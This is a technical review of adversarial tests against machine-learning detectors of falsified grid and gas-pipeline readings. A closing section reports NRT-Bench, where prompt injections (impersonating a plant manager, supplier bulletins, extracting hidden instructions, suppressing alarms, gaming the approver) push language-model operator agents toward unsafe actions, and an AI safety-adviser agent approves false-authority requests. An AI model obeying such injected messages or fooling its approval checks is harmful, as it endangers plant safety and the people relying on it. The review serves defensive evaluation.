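A residual test checks whether the readings in one snapshot agree with each other. Readings can agree and still describe a state that the grid is never in at that time of day, or one that it could not have reached in the past minute. Researchers therefore trained models on past data to detect such states. Some are classifiers that learn from labelled examples of attacks. Others are autoencoders, neural networks that compress and reconstruct normal readings and raise an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. Some detectors also use network traffic, such as the number and size of messages between devices.

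In an adversarial test of such a detector, the attacker searches among errors of the form Hc, which leave the residual unchanged, for one that the detector also classifies as normal.

Early tests were less demanding. Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, believed theirs was the first study of industrial control systems to cover both attacks on trained classifiers and a defence. They used about 78,000 data points from a scaled-down power system with two generators and four breakers, built by Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The simulated attacker had the training data but not the detectors, two kinds of decision-tree model. The team calculated harmful changes to the data using a separate neural network, then tried them on the decision trees.

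Anthi and colleagues report that F1 fell by 16 percentage points for one detector and 20 for the other. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of attacks caught. The 16-point drop does not match the paper's own baseline, since that detector scored 0.67 on unaltered test data and 0.57 under the worst attack, a drop of 10 points. Under most attack settings, its score rose. The same detector had scored 0.93 in earlier cross-validation, and the paper does not explain the gap.

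The method also did not require the altered readings to be consistent with the physics of the grid, so an ordinary residual test might have caught some of them. The study is better evidence that learned detectors needed adversarial testing than it is of how much an attack would degrade them.

### Attacks learned from past measurements

Several studies from 2026 do not assume that the attacker knows the grid. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, gave their attacker 1,440 past snapshots of measurements and the general form of the power-flow equations, but no network map or line data. A neural network learned from the snapshots which combinations of readings are physically plausible, then shifted the current readings towards another plausible combination. The tests covered six standard power networks with 14 to 200 buses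 and used real demand patterns from Pittsburgh.

With the residual test set to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, 95.1 per cent of the attacked snapshots passed. A learned detector based on reconstruction error let 96.9 per cent through. About 95 per cent of unattacked snapshots passed too, so an alarm from either detector did not indicate whether an attack was under way. Tripling the size of the attack raised the detection rate only to 7.6 per cent for the residual test and 5.4 per cent for the learned detector.

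Xiao and Weng argue that a more sophisticated detector of the same kind would not help. A residual measures how far the readings are from anything physically possible, and these attacks stay close to what is possible.

Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, found an exception. On grids of 14 and 118 buses, they tested three published methods that use neural networks to fabricate a full set of readings. Their attacker has old SCADA records but no model of the grid, and can replace everything the substations send to the control centre.

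The standard residual test caught between 1 and 5 per cent of these attacks, about the same as its false-alarm rate of 4.5 per cent. Detectors trained on the older Hc attacks scored at least 0.96 on those attacks but between 0 and 0.69 on the new ones.

The fabricated readings were too consistent, however, because a neural network that learns to reproduce measurements tends to smooth away the random errors found in real ones. In the three-meter example, this would be like receiving three readings of exactly 110. Their squared residuals would add up to zero, which almost never happens with real meters. On the 118-bus network, the median sum was about 355 for genuine data and no more than 16 for the attacks. Liu, Wu and Liu therefore added a lower threshold to the standard test, so that it also raises an alarm when the readings agree too well. The modified test caught 89 to 99 per cent of the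 attacks, with false alarms on about 4 per cent of normal snapshots, and needed no examples of attacks.

The lower threshold is easy to add, but it catches only fabricated readings, not shifted ones. If the attacker adds 10 to each of the three genuine readings, their random errors don't change and the total stays at 2, which is a normal value. The same holds for every attack of the form Hc. Xiao and Weng's method also adds a shift to genuine readings, so the lower threshold would probably miss most of those attacks too.

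Detection also fell to between 70 and 88 per cent when the simulated meter errors did not follow the independent normal distributions that the main experiments assumed. Liu, Wu and Liu left out attackers who adapt to the new test.

Hoque and colleagues tested a detector against an attacker who responds to it. On a 14-bus network, this attacker knew the grid model and could see how suspicious the detector rated each attempt. A search procedure tried many errors of the form Hc, kept the ones rated least suspicious and varied them again. When some lines had no meters, the detector caught only 26 per cent of the false readings. Training it on attacks of this kind raised that to 53 per cent but made it perform somewhat worse on ordinary data.

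### Near-copies in the test data

Developers usually train a detector on part of a dataset and test it on the rest. With power grid recordings, the way they split the data can inflate the score.

Hoque and colleagues cut a public set of recordings into 1,529 half-second windows, each showing either normal operation or one of five types of attack. They tested the same model, a random forest, in four ways and scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six classes.

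| How the test windows were chosen | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| At random from all the recordings | 0.96 |
| In whole blocks of time | 0.93 |
| From the period just after the training data, at eight different points | 0.88 on average |
| From the last quarter of each recording | 0.80 |

Neighbouring half-second windows are almost identical, so when the windows are shuffled, nearly every test window has a close copy in the training data. The model can score well by recognising that copy, a problem known as leakage. Keeping blocks of time together removes most of the leakage and lowers the score by 0.03. Hoque and colleagues attribute the rest of the decline to changes in the data over time, which a detector in a real control room would face every day.

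They repeated the comparison with four other types of model. All five scored between 0.05 and 0.12 lower when they had to predict later data from earlier data than they did on shuffled data. The model that made most use of changes over time scored highest on shuffled data, at 0.99, and its score fell the most. On the stricter test, the four strongest models were within 0.03 of each other. The choice of test therefore mattered more than the choice of model, and a ranking based on shuffled data would be little help to a utility choosing which detector to buy.

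Even the lower scores may overstate the detector's ability. The dataset contains a separate recording session for each type of attack, so a model could learn to recognise the session instead of the attack. The two most influential inputs were the number of network packets and their total size, which may reflect how busy the network was that day. The detector also scored a perfect 1.00 on false data injection, but the injected data in these recordings made the electrical current vary about 11 standard deviations more than normal, which an attack of the form Hc need not do.

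### From a benchmark to a control room

Removing leakage makes a benchmark score more accurate, but the score still does not measure operational security. Almost all the attacks are simulated because, as *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (Falas, Asprou and colleagues, 2026) explains, real ones are rare and staging them on a working grid would be unsafe. A detector trained on simulated attacks learns the kinds of attack that researchers have thought of. It can fail almost completely on others. Liu, Wu and Liu obtained scores near zero with new attacks.

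The networks are also small. Studies repeatedly use the same few standard cases, mostly with between 14 and 118 buses, while a large transmission operator's model can have thousands. Hoque and colleagues provide direct evidence that network size matters. Their test relies on the observation that a grid's normal states follow demand and so fall into a few regular patterns. It raises an alarm when the estimated state does not fit those patterns, even if the residual is normal.

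On the 14-bus network, this test caught all 50 attacks that shifted a voltage angle by 0.02 degrees per step. On the 118-bus network it caught 48 per cent of them, although a theoretical calculation had predicted nearly all. The threshold was stricter in practice on the larger network, where 1.1 per cent of normal runs triggered false alarms, compared with 5.3 per cent on the smaller one. An alternative test, which compares each estimate with a short-term forecast, caught 10 and 14 per cent of these slow attacks on the 14-bus and 118-bus networks respectively. Both tests caught every attack at 0.1 degrees per step or faster.

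Assumptions about access can bias results in the other direction. An attacker who can replace all of a utility's telemetry, or who has an exact and current model of its grid, is much more capable than most real intruders. Hoque and colleagues found, as in the three-meter example, that an attacker with partial knowledge makes large, inconsistent changes and is the easiest to detect. The very low detection rates in these studies are therefore close to a worst case. High detection rates against attackers who do not adapt are closer to a best case, and averaging the two would not give a realistic figure.

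False alarms are the most practical problem. Hoque and colleagues also tested a detector on two-minute windows of recorded control traffic. It caught 98 per cent of the windows in which an attacker blocked reports and 87 per cent of those with replayed messages, but only 11 per cent of those in which the attacker changed a value. It read only message headers, which do not contain the values. It also raised a false alarm in 2.4 per cent of normal windows, or about six times in an eight-hour shift. Hoque and colleagues warn that a real control room would need a much lower rate.

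The benchmark makes this rate look better than it is, because 9 per cent of its windows contained attacks. On the published figures, about two-thirds of the alarms in the test were genuine. Suppose a utility runs the same detector for a year and suffers one attack, an hour-long replay of messages. The year has 262,800 two-minute windows, and 30 of them fall within the attack. With the same accuracy on each type of window as in the benchmark, the detector would raise about 26 genuine alarms and about 6,300 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real.

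Percentages from different studies are also hard to compare. Liu, Wu and Liu report a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent per snapshot, which would mean about 19 false alarms in an eight-hour shift if the estimator runs once a minute, whereas the rates that Hoque and colleagues report for slow attacks apply to runs of 40 steps.

Finally, few of these scores measure harm. Many studies count an attack as a success if it passes the residual test, even if it barely moves the estimate. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (2026) addresses this by fixing the detector's threshold and measuring both how often the attack passes and how far it moves the estimated state. That is a better measure, but neither this paper nor the work of Xiao and Weng, Liu, Wu and Liu, and Hoque and colleagues goes beyond the estimate. None of them simulated an operator who might recognise the error, or an assistant whose safety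 check uses the same false data. False pressure and flow readings raise a similar question for gas pipelines, although pipeline physics gives operators different checks.

### Physics-informed models and protected meters

Instead of adding another detector, defenders can also build an estimator that is harder to mislead with false data. Falas and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the state of a 118-bus grid from power readings. They penalised it for errors in voltages and angles and for answers that contradicted the power-flow equations, with the balance between the two penalties adjusting automatically during training. They did not expose the network to any attacks until they tested it.

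The attacker knew the grid model and could alter readings in one area of 10 to 16 buses. The new network's average error was 55 per cent lower than that of a similar network with fixed penalties, and its error was lower in all three areas attacked. Under stricter attacks, which also imitated the normal pattern of residuals, the new network's error rose by 71 per cent and the fixed-penalty network's by 177 per cent.

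These are improvements over other neural networks. Falas and colleagues do not compare their estimator with the conventional one, and they report no detection or false-alarm rates, so an operator could not tell from the results how often an attack would go unnoticed.

The false readings in these tests are close to what a different, valid state would produce, so the equations alone cannot expose them. A network that resists them must rely partly on the normal conditions in its training data, so it might also discount true readings during an unusual event, when operators most need them. The published tests cover only attacked snapshots, and the training data came only from steady operation.

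Protecting meters is an older defense with a firmer mathematical basis. Suppose the third meter in the example is secure and reads 99, while the attacker controls the other two. The attacker can no longer add 10 to all three readings. The highest estimate that stays within the threshold comes from readings of 102, 102 and 99, which average 101 and have squared residuals totaling 6. Securing one meter therefore limits the possible error to about 1 megawatt, where previously it had no limit.

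On a full grid, the utility has to protect enough meters to determine every unknown from their readings alone. No error of the form Hc can then leave all the protected readings unchanged. The 14-bus network with 54 measurements needs at least 13 well-chosen protected meters. Protecting fewer still helps. When Xiao and Weng limited the number of meters their attacker could alter, the attacks became gradually easier to detect, and below a certain number the share that went undetected dropped sharply.

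But locks and fences protect only the meter itself. In Falas and colleagues' study, the attacker alters readings as they cross the utility's wide-area network, and in Liu, Wu and Liu's study, the attacker sits between the substations and the control centre. A meter is protected in the mathematical sense only if its reading reaches the estimator unaltered.

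## Falsified data in gas pipeline operation and leak detection

Falsified readings can mislead gas pipeline operators much as they mislead grid operators. But gas moves slowly and the pipe stores it, so an attacker has the added difficulty of making false readings fit the events of the past few hours as well as each other.

### Slow pressure and stored gas

A disturbance spreads across a power grid within seconds, but a pressure change in a gas pipeline travels no faster than sound. *A Bilevel Optimization Framework for Adversarial Control of Gas Pipeline Operations* (Katale, Gao and colleagues, 2025) simulates a network in which sound travels through the gas at 350 metres per second and the longest pipes run for 100 kilometres. A pressure change at one end of such a pipe takes nearly five minutes to reach the other, and pressures can take hours to settle.

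The pressures at the two ends of a pipe, p₁ and p₂, determine the flow q between them. A standard approximation is

q = √(p₁² − p₂²) / K

where K is the pipe's resistance, which is higher for long, narrow or rough pipes. With 5 megapascals at one end and 4 at the other, the square root is 3. If the far end drops to 3 megapascals, it becomes 4, so the flow rises by a third. Compressors raise the pressure and valves add resistance, and operators use both to direct the gas.

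Losada Carreño, Scaglione and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Model for Attack Vector Vulnerability Analysis on Power and Gas*, modelled an intruder who takes control of a compressor station and stops it from boosting the pressure. If pressure downstream falls too far, the pipeline company has to cut supplies to gas-fired power plants. In some parts of the United States, up to 7,000 megawatts of generation may depend on a single station.

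The gas inside a pipeline, known as line pack, acts as a buffer. Customers can draw on it when they need more gas than is entering the pipe, and a leak can drain it for a while before anyone runs short. A 30-kilometre pipe in the smaller of Katale and colleagues' two networks holds about 143 tonnes, more than three hours of flow at 12 kilograms per second. Operators calculate line pack from pressures and temperatures because no meter measures it directly, so a false pressure reading also makes the calculated amount wrong.

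### A leak below the alarm threshold

The simplest way to look for leaks is mass balance, which compares the gas entering a pipe with the gas leaving it and the change in storage:

unaccounted gas = gas in − gas out − increase in line pack

Suppose 1,000 units of gas enter a pipeline in one hour, 990 leave and storage rises by 2. The remaining 8 units may have leaked, but an inlet meter that reads 0.8 per cent too high would give the same result. The operator has set the alarm at 10 units to avoid constant false alarms, so the missing 8 do not trigger it. If this continued for a day, the balance would show 192 missing units. Random errors are unlikely to explain a gap that large, but a biased meter still could.

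An attacker can use the storage term to hide a bigger leak. Suppose that of every 1,000 units entering the pipe each hour, 20 escape, 978 leave at the outlet and 2 go into storage. False pressure readings that make storage appear to rise by 13 leave only 9 units unaccounted for, and the alarm does not sound. But the attacker has to add another 11 false units of storage every hour. If the pipe holds 3,300 units, roughly in proportion to the 30-kilometre example, its pressure readings will be 8 per cent too high after a day and still rising, whereas the same false addition worked indefinitely in the three-meter grid example.

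An attacker could falsify the outlet flow meter for longer more easily, because the same error of 11 units works every hour. The deception could last until somebody compared the reading with the customer's own meter.

### What learned detectors add

When flow varies a lot, a fixed threshold either produces false alarms whenever conditions change or is too high to catch small leaks. A learned detector instead learns from past or simulated data how pressure, temperature and flow normally move together. *Pipeline leakage detection using machine learning techniques* describes a detector trained on simulated pipelines that carry oil and gas at once, where mass balance and fixed thresholds often perform poorly.

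Laboratory scores for learned detectors can be close to perfect. One detector reportedly scored 100 per cent on a six-metre loop of pipe that carried air and water and had two small holes the researchers could open. From five seconds of readings by two pressure sensors, it had to tell whether there was no leak, one leak or two. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims* (Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the detector as part of the same research programme.

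Suleiman and colleagues measured an accuracy of 93.3 per cent when they tested the detector on flow conditions included in its training data. Accuracy fell to 59.1 per cent when they held back each of 15 flow conditions in turn, training on the other 14 and testing on the one left out. About nine-tenths of the drop came from the new split, and the rest from removing the air and water flow speeds from the model's inputs.

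In more than half of the remaining errors, the detector confused one leak with two. Based on the published error rates, it correctly judged whether there was a leak in about 82 per cent of cases, though always answering "leak" would have been right in 67 per cent. It missed 10.2 per cent of the leak samples and raised a false alarm on 34.1 per cent of the leak-free ones. With one decision every five seconds, that would be about 245 false alarms an hour when there was no leak. A neural network halved the false-alarm rate, but its overall accuracy was about the same.

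A short laboratory loop with steady flow can't provide an error rate for a real pipeline, and the audit involved no attacker. It still matters for adversarial testing because testers must first measure performance under unfamiliar flow conditions to distinguish leaks that an attacker hid from leaks the detector would have missed anyway. If operators have learned to ignore the detector, an attacker also has little need to deceive it.

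### Falsified pressure readings

In *A Deep Learning-based Framework for Conducting Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2017) tried to get false readings past a neural network detector. They used recordings from a laboratory-scale gas pipeline with a pump, a relief valve and one pressure meter. The detector predicted each pressure reading from the ten previous sets of signals and raised an alarm if the prediction error was too large at one moment or built up over time.

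The simulated attacker could intercept the pressure signal, and in some scenarios every other signal too, but knew nothing about the detector. It trained one neural network to produce false readings and another to imitate a detector, and each improved by competing with the other. The attacker aimed to report a pressure 4 or 8 units below the true value, in a system where pressure normally ranged from 0 to 40. A controller acting on such readings might keep pumping into a pipe that was already too full.

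Feng and colleagues report that the method could achieve its goals while evading the detector. But they used only recordings of a pipeline, so no controller reacted to the false readings and no pressure rose. The attacker also trained on the same roughly 31 hours of recordings 50 times. Feng and colleagues designed the method to learn from live signals because they thought a real attacker generally could not store the data. The same amount of training on a live system would take about two months.

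Katale and colleagues' October 2025 study did simulate the consequences, but the system it targets contains no machine learning. A conventional estimator calculates the pressure everywhere in the network from a few sensors and a physical model. A controller forecasts pressures several steps ahead and chooses compressor and valve settings that keep them near their targets without abrupt changes. It repeats the calculation whenever new readings arrive.

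The study describes the attack as a problem with two levels. At the upper level, the attacker sends no commands to compressors or valves, but adds errors to the pressure readings, chosen so that the network delivers as little gas as possible while the residual stays below the alarm threshold at every step. At the lower level, the controller chooses the best settings according to the false readings. For example, if a delivery point's pressure looks higher than it is, the controller tends to send less gas there.

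A set of equations exactly describes the controller's best response, so Katale and colleagues could insert those equations into the attacker's problem and solve both levels together. This shortcut would not work directly on a neural-network controller, so a red team would probably have to search by trial and error, as Siemens did in the SPADES project.

The smaller network has 15 nodes, three each of supply points, compressors, junctions, valves and delivery points. The attacker could falsify the network's pressure readings and had an exact model of the system. Over an eight-hour attack, deliveries fell by 4.15 per cent on average and by 8.57 per cent at worst, and the alarm never sounded. If the average held for the full eight hours, customers lost about as much gas as they would normally receive in 20 minutes.

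The larger network has 24 nodes and a layout derived from European pipeline data. Deliveries there also fell for most of the attack, although the study gives no percentage. A few residuals crossed the alarm threshold. In a variant of the attack, half the sensor readings were missing at each step, and the residual stayed below the threshold almost throughout.

Some of this success depends on how the alarm was designed. On the 15-node network, its threshold was seven and a half times the typical error of a single pressure sensor, and the attacker had to pass only a check on pressures. A pipeline company also measures the gas it delivers, because customers pay for it. A 4 per cent shortfall might look like ordinary variation in demand on one afternoon, but it would be harder to overlook if it lasted for weeks.

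How a human operator responds would matter too. Losada Carreño and colleagues wrote in 2019 that pipeline operations relied entirely on experienced operators' judgement, and they used an optimiser only as a best-case stand-in for them. TC Energy's compressor optimiser shows that practice has changed since then, but a supervisor there still approves each change. Katale and colleagues' controller acts alone, and they list tests with human operators as future work.

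### The largest leak that stays hidden

An attacker who wants to cause an undetected leak may not need false data. Stahlhofen, Artelt and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Leakage Detectors in Water Distribution Networks*, searched for the location where the largest leak could go undetected. Their attacker has no access to sensors or computers and chooses only where and when to make a hole.

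For each location and starting time, the search looks for the largest simulated hole that causes no alarm during a three-hour leak. It then picks the location with the largest such hole. The study's detector was a simple learned model that predicted the pressure at each sensor from the pressures at all the others. It raised an alarm when its predictions were too far from the measured pressures.

Stahlhofen and colleagues tested it on simulated networks with 31 and 782 junctions. The weakest points in both were close to the water sources, where so much water flows that a leak barely lowers the pressure. On the larger network, the detector missed holes of 100 square centimetres, about 11 centimetres across, at several such points. One sensor stood next to a storage tank but measured only the water flowing in, so it did not help detect leaks on the other side.

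The researchers then assumed that the utility would guard locations near its sources, so they excluded those locations from the search. On the larger network, the largest hole that stayed hidden was 80 square centimetres, or about 10 centimetres across. The search there covered only three starting times because simulating every time would have taken too long, so a larger leak might go undetected at another time.

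The same test would suit gas pipelines because its result is in physical units and applies to a corroded weld as well as to sabotage. A pipeline version would need a gas flow simulator and should report the leak in kilograms per second, since the same hole releases more gas at higher pressure. For the mass-balance alarm described above, the leak's location would not matter if the meters were accurate, because any leak just under 10 units an hour would go undetected.

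Location would probably matter for a pressure-based detector. In the water network, valves that regulate the pressure after each source also smoothed out the signs of a leak, and a compressor that automatically restores lost pressure might do the same. But the water network's map of weak points would not apply to a gas pipeline, because water barely compresses and a water main has no equivalent of line pack.

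### From a simulator to a working pipeline

The basic weakness in these studies does not depend on a particular simulator. A mass balance needs true pressures to distinguish stored gas from lost gas, and a residual test cannot reject false readings that fit its own model. The sizes of the effects are much less certain. Katale and colleagues' figure of 4.15 per cent depends on their pipe sizes, alarm threshold and controller settings, and on the assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge. They expect that an attacker with an imperfect model would usually do less harm and might be easier to detect.

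They also left out changes in temperature, elevation and gas composition, which would make a real pipeline harder for both the attacker and the operator to model. An operator with a less accurate model has to tolerate larger residuals, so an attacker can alter the data more without being detected.

Tests on recorded data miss complications that arise in real communications networks. In *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems* (2024), Erba, Murillo and colleagues combined a simulated water system with a software copy of its control network and tried 25 ways of hiding an attack from a learned detector. They point out that several published methods would require an attacker to know future readings or change stored ones, because many detectors analyze readings from several moments together. Feng and colleagues' attacker avoids this problem by using earlier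 readings to generate only the next one.

Some methods of hiding an attack also malfunctioned on the network. In an attack that made a water tank overflow, the detector flagged 25 per cent of the attack period when the attacker hid nothing. When the attacker replaced current values with old ones, it flagged 32 per cent, because the old values clashed with the other readings. When the attacker resent whole recorded messages, network errors froze some of the readings, and the detector flagged only 5 per cent. The malfunction hid the attack better than a clean replay did, and testing on a stored dataset could not have shown this.

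Some evidence suggests that intruders can get the access these studies assume. Gauthier, in *Securing Oil and Gas OT Operations in 2026*, an article from the security company Dragos, writes that a group called Voltzite was inside US pipeline operations in 2025, learning what would make those operations stop. Learning how to stop a pipeline still requires much less knowledge than having an exact model of its estimator and controller.

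### No public test by a pipeline operator

A search of the preprint server arXiv, the general web and an industry conference programme found no public adversarial test of AI used by an oil or gas pipeline operator. The search did not cover news archives separately or look specifically for tests of models that monitor compressors or inspect aerial and satellite images, so such tests may exist.

API, the American oil and gas industry association, held its cybersecurity conference in November 2026. The programme included several talks on securing AI agents and one on offensive security in industrial control systems (API, 2026). None of the titles mentions an adversarial test of AI that monitors pipelines, although a title is only weak evidence of what a speaker presented.

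Academic researchers have also paid more attention to water systems than to gas pipelines. *FEVA-ICS*, published by Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues in June 2026, benchmarks attacks on 14 learned detectors using data from water systems. Of the eight earlier attack studies in its table, only one, by Feng and colleagues, is listed with a gas pipeline dataset. Another study, *Adversarial Example Attack Analysis of Low-Dimensional Industrial Control Network System Dataset*, covers attacks on models trained with natural gas data.

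Another gap is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the records a model learns from. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Katale and colleagues tested this on a pipeline model. In *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025) changed labels in a dataset as well as a detector's inputs.

Pipeline companies commission conventional security tests. Kroll's *Combining Offsec and OT Expertise to Strengthen a Major Oil Pipeline* describes a penetration test and a review of the operational technology at one large operator. CESER, the US Energy Department's office for energy security, offers exercises with hands-on adversarial testing to the energy sector, including oil and gas companies. Neither source describes an attack on an AI model.

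Some companies may test their models without publishing the results. Electrical Review's *If AI is compromised, what fails next in critical energy operations?* cites a 2026 forecast report in which 9 per cent of energy organisations said they ran AI red-teaming exercises. That figure covers the whole energy industry and does not show whether any of the exercises involved a leak detector or a compressor.

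## Prompt injection against a simulated control room run by language models

Most of the attacks described so far falsify numbers, but prompt injection works through text, such as a work request or a supplier's bulletin. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks in *NRT-Bench*, a benchmark from the security company AIM Intelligence and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. It simulates the control room of a nuclear power plant, not a grid or pipeline, with language models doing the operators' jobs.

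The benchmark's success rates therefore do not apply to grids or pipelines. The structure of the test is more relevant, because grid and pipeline control rooms also divide authority among several people, receive messages from regulators, crews and suppliers, and require approval for risky actions. But the benchmark gives language models far more responsibility than CAISO's outage assistant has.

### Five operators and four routes for hostile messages

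Five AI agents run the simulated plant. A senior reactor operator has final command, a reactor operator handles the reactor side, and a turbine operator handles the steam side. An auxiliary operator can take only low-impact actions in the field. The fifth, a safety adviser, reviews the others' decisions. In each run, all five use the same language model, so the adviser is likely to share the weaknesses of the agents it reviews.

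The agents talk to each other over an internal message system that the attacker cannot write to. Hostile messages can reach them by four routes:

- An outsider sends regulatory notices, public inquiries or requests for work.
- An impostor claims to be a manager or a member of the maintenance staff.
- A compromised supplier sends advisories or draft changes to procedures.
- A compromised software agent produces output that the operators may consult.

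All four have plausible counterparts on a grid. For example, a contractor can file an outage request, and a forecasting tool can pass its summary to another assistant.

The attacker can send up to ten messages in a session. After each one, it learns which defence, if any, blocked the message, which agents reacted, how many alarms are active, and whether the message disturbed any safety function. It also sees a short excerpt of what the agents wrote. A real outsider would rarely get such detailed feedback. The benchmark also has a setting that reveals the full state of the plant, but Lee and colleagues did not test it.

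Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the attacks. It chose from four broad strategies: claiming authority, creating urgency, escalating gradually, and trying to extract or exploit the system's hidden instructions.

### Graded approval and simulated harm

A fixed table assigns every action an agent proposes to one of six levels of authority, or forbids it. The level depends on the type of action, whether the equipment is safety-related, and whether the plant is in a normal, abnormal or emergency state. Reading an instrument is always at the lowest level. A major adjustment to safety equipment is at level 3 in normal operation and level 4 in an emergency, and bypassing a safety system is always forbidden. The agents cannot set the level, so an attacker cannot lower it by persuading an agent to call a dangerous action routine.

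Low-impact actions take effect immediately. Higher-impact ones go to a console that stands in for a human approver and follows fixed rules.

The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, such as controlling the nuclear reaction and removing heat from the core. At each time step, it calculates whether each function is intact, degraded or lost. An attack succeeds only if the plant loses at least one of the six, at which point the run ends. Alarming output from an agent does not count as a success on its own.

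The simulated plant provides a more objective measure of harm than the many language model tests that use a second model to judge whether a response is harmful. It also goes further than most studies of false grid measurements, which stopped at the operator's estimate of the grid's state. A grid version could count overloaded lines or disconnected customers, and a pipeline version could count pressures outside their limits.

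### Results for 149 replayed sessions

For the main comparison, Lee and colleagues sent the messages from 149 recorded attack sessions, in the same order, to teams running on four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B. They call these frontier models, but all four are small, and their makers have since released much stronger ones.

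| Model | Successful attacks, out of 149 | Sessions that beat only this model | Most successful type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 (11.4%) | 13 | Impersonating the plant manager (5 of 19) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 (8.7%) | 7 | Gaming the stand-in approver (3 of 14) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 (12.1%) | 9 | Suppressing a pressure alarm (7 of 18) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 (11.4%) | 8 | Escalating gradually (4 of 13) |

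The success rates are too close to rank the models. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 5 to 14 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 8 to 18 per cent for Gemma 4.

Fifty of the 149 sessions, about a third, beat at least one model, and none beat all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' vulnerabilities are almost disjoint, but the failures overlapped slightly more than chance would predict. If the four models had failed independently at the rates in the table, about 55 sessions would have beaten at least one model, including about 8 that beat exactly two and 1 that beat three, and almost certainly none would have beaten all four. The published counts imply that 11 sessions beat exactly two models and 2 beat three.

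The models may have different weaknesses, as the last column of the table suggests, or each attack may have roughly a one-in-nine chance of succeeding against any of them. In the second case, another run would produce a different list of failures for the same model. Lee and colleagues ran each model only once on these sessions, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is right. The largest contrast, in which Gemma 4 failed 7 of 18 alarm-suppression sessions and GPT-5.4 mini failed 1, suggests a real difference. But with nine types of attack and four models to compare, one or two gaps that large could occur by chance.

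### Approving one model on another's test

Under either explanation, a test of one model is a poor basis for approving another. Suppose a utility tests an assistant built on GPT-5.4 mini and records the 17 attack sessions that succeed. If the supplier later switches to Qwen3.5 and the utility repeats only those sessions, it would miss at least 13 of the 17 that succeed against Qwen3.5, because at most 4 of the recorded sessions succeed against any other model. The utility would need to repeat the full set, including the attacks that failed against the first model.

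Dropping a type of attack because earlier models resisted it would also be risky. In separate tests, suppressing the pressure alarm worked in only 7.8 per cent of sessions on GPT-5.4 mini and 14.1 per cent on Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues list resistance to this attack among "universally robust defences", but it was the most successful attack on Gemma 4.

Lee and colleagues suggest using the differences between models as a defence. Requiring a panel of all four models to agree on every action would have blocked all 50 sessions in which the attack succeeded. They describe this as an upper bound because they combined the results of separate runs and never ran a panel.

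A veto would also give attackers a new target. During a coolant leak, operators have to authorise emergency cooling water, and an attacker who persuaded one panel member to refuse could delay the water. Grid operators face similar decisions about disconnecting some customers to prevent a wider blackout.

### Defences that helped one model and not another

The separate tests on GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 used newly written attacks, with 574 valid sessions for each model. Lee and colleagues switched two defences on and off. One was a set of ten guardrails, including checks on message signatures, a two-person rule and a requirement to cite procedures. The other was the safety adviser, which in these runs could comment but not veto. The plant started either in normal operation or with a small coolant leak.

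| Starting condition | Guardrails | Adviser | GPT-5.4 mini: attacks that succeeded | Claude Haiku 4.5: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Off | Off | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Normal | Off | On | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Normal | On | Off | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Normal | On | On | 1.4% | 43.1% |
| Coolant leak | Off | Off | 23.6% | 40.8% |
| Coolant leak | Off | On | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | On | Off | 29.2% | 44.4% |
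| Coolant leak | On | On | 29.2% | 33.3% |

In normal operation with the adviser present, the guardrails cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 mini from 18.1 to 1.4 per cent but raised it against Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33.3 to 43.1 per cent. Adding the adviser when the guardrails were already on also lowered the rate for GPT-5.4 mini and raised it for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Part of the explanation is in the logs, where the adviser running on Claude Haiku 4.5 approved many requests from people falsely claiming authority, while the one running on GPT-5.4 mini rejected the same requests. Lee and colleagues also suspect that Claude Haiku 4.5 more often expressed harmful decisions in ordinary prose, which guardrails designed for structured requests did not detect.

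The evidence that the defences helped GPT-5.4 mini is stronger than the evidence that they hurt Claude Haiku 4.5. Each row of the table covers about 72 sessions per model, so two rows can differ by around 15 percentage points by chance. The fall from 18.1 to 1.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini is larger than that, but the 9.8-point rise for Claude Haiku 4.5 could be chance. Averaged over all settings, the guardrails lowered the rate for GPT-5.4 mini from 27.1 to 20.2 per cent and left Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly unchanged, at 36.4 per cent without them and 38.5 with them.

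The adviser's effect also changed with the state of the plant. During a coolant leak with the guardrails off, adding the adviser raised the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 mini from 23.6 to 40.3 per cent. A utility that tested this defence only in calm conditions would have concluded that it helps.

Lee and colleagues caution that their largest contrast, 1.4 against 43.1 per cent, comes from a single setting and needs to be replicated. Even so, a supplier's claim that its guardrails stop a certain share of attacks is little use unless the supplier also names the model and the operating conditions.

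### Replayed attacks and adaptive ones

The fresh attacks were much more successful than the replayed ones, and they reversed the order of the two models.

| Model | Fresh attacks that succeeded | Replayed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was clearly the weaker of the two models compared under fresh attacks. It had the lowest rate of the four models in the replay results, so a buyer who saw only those results might choose it.

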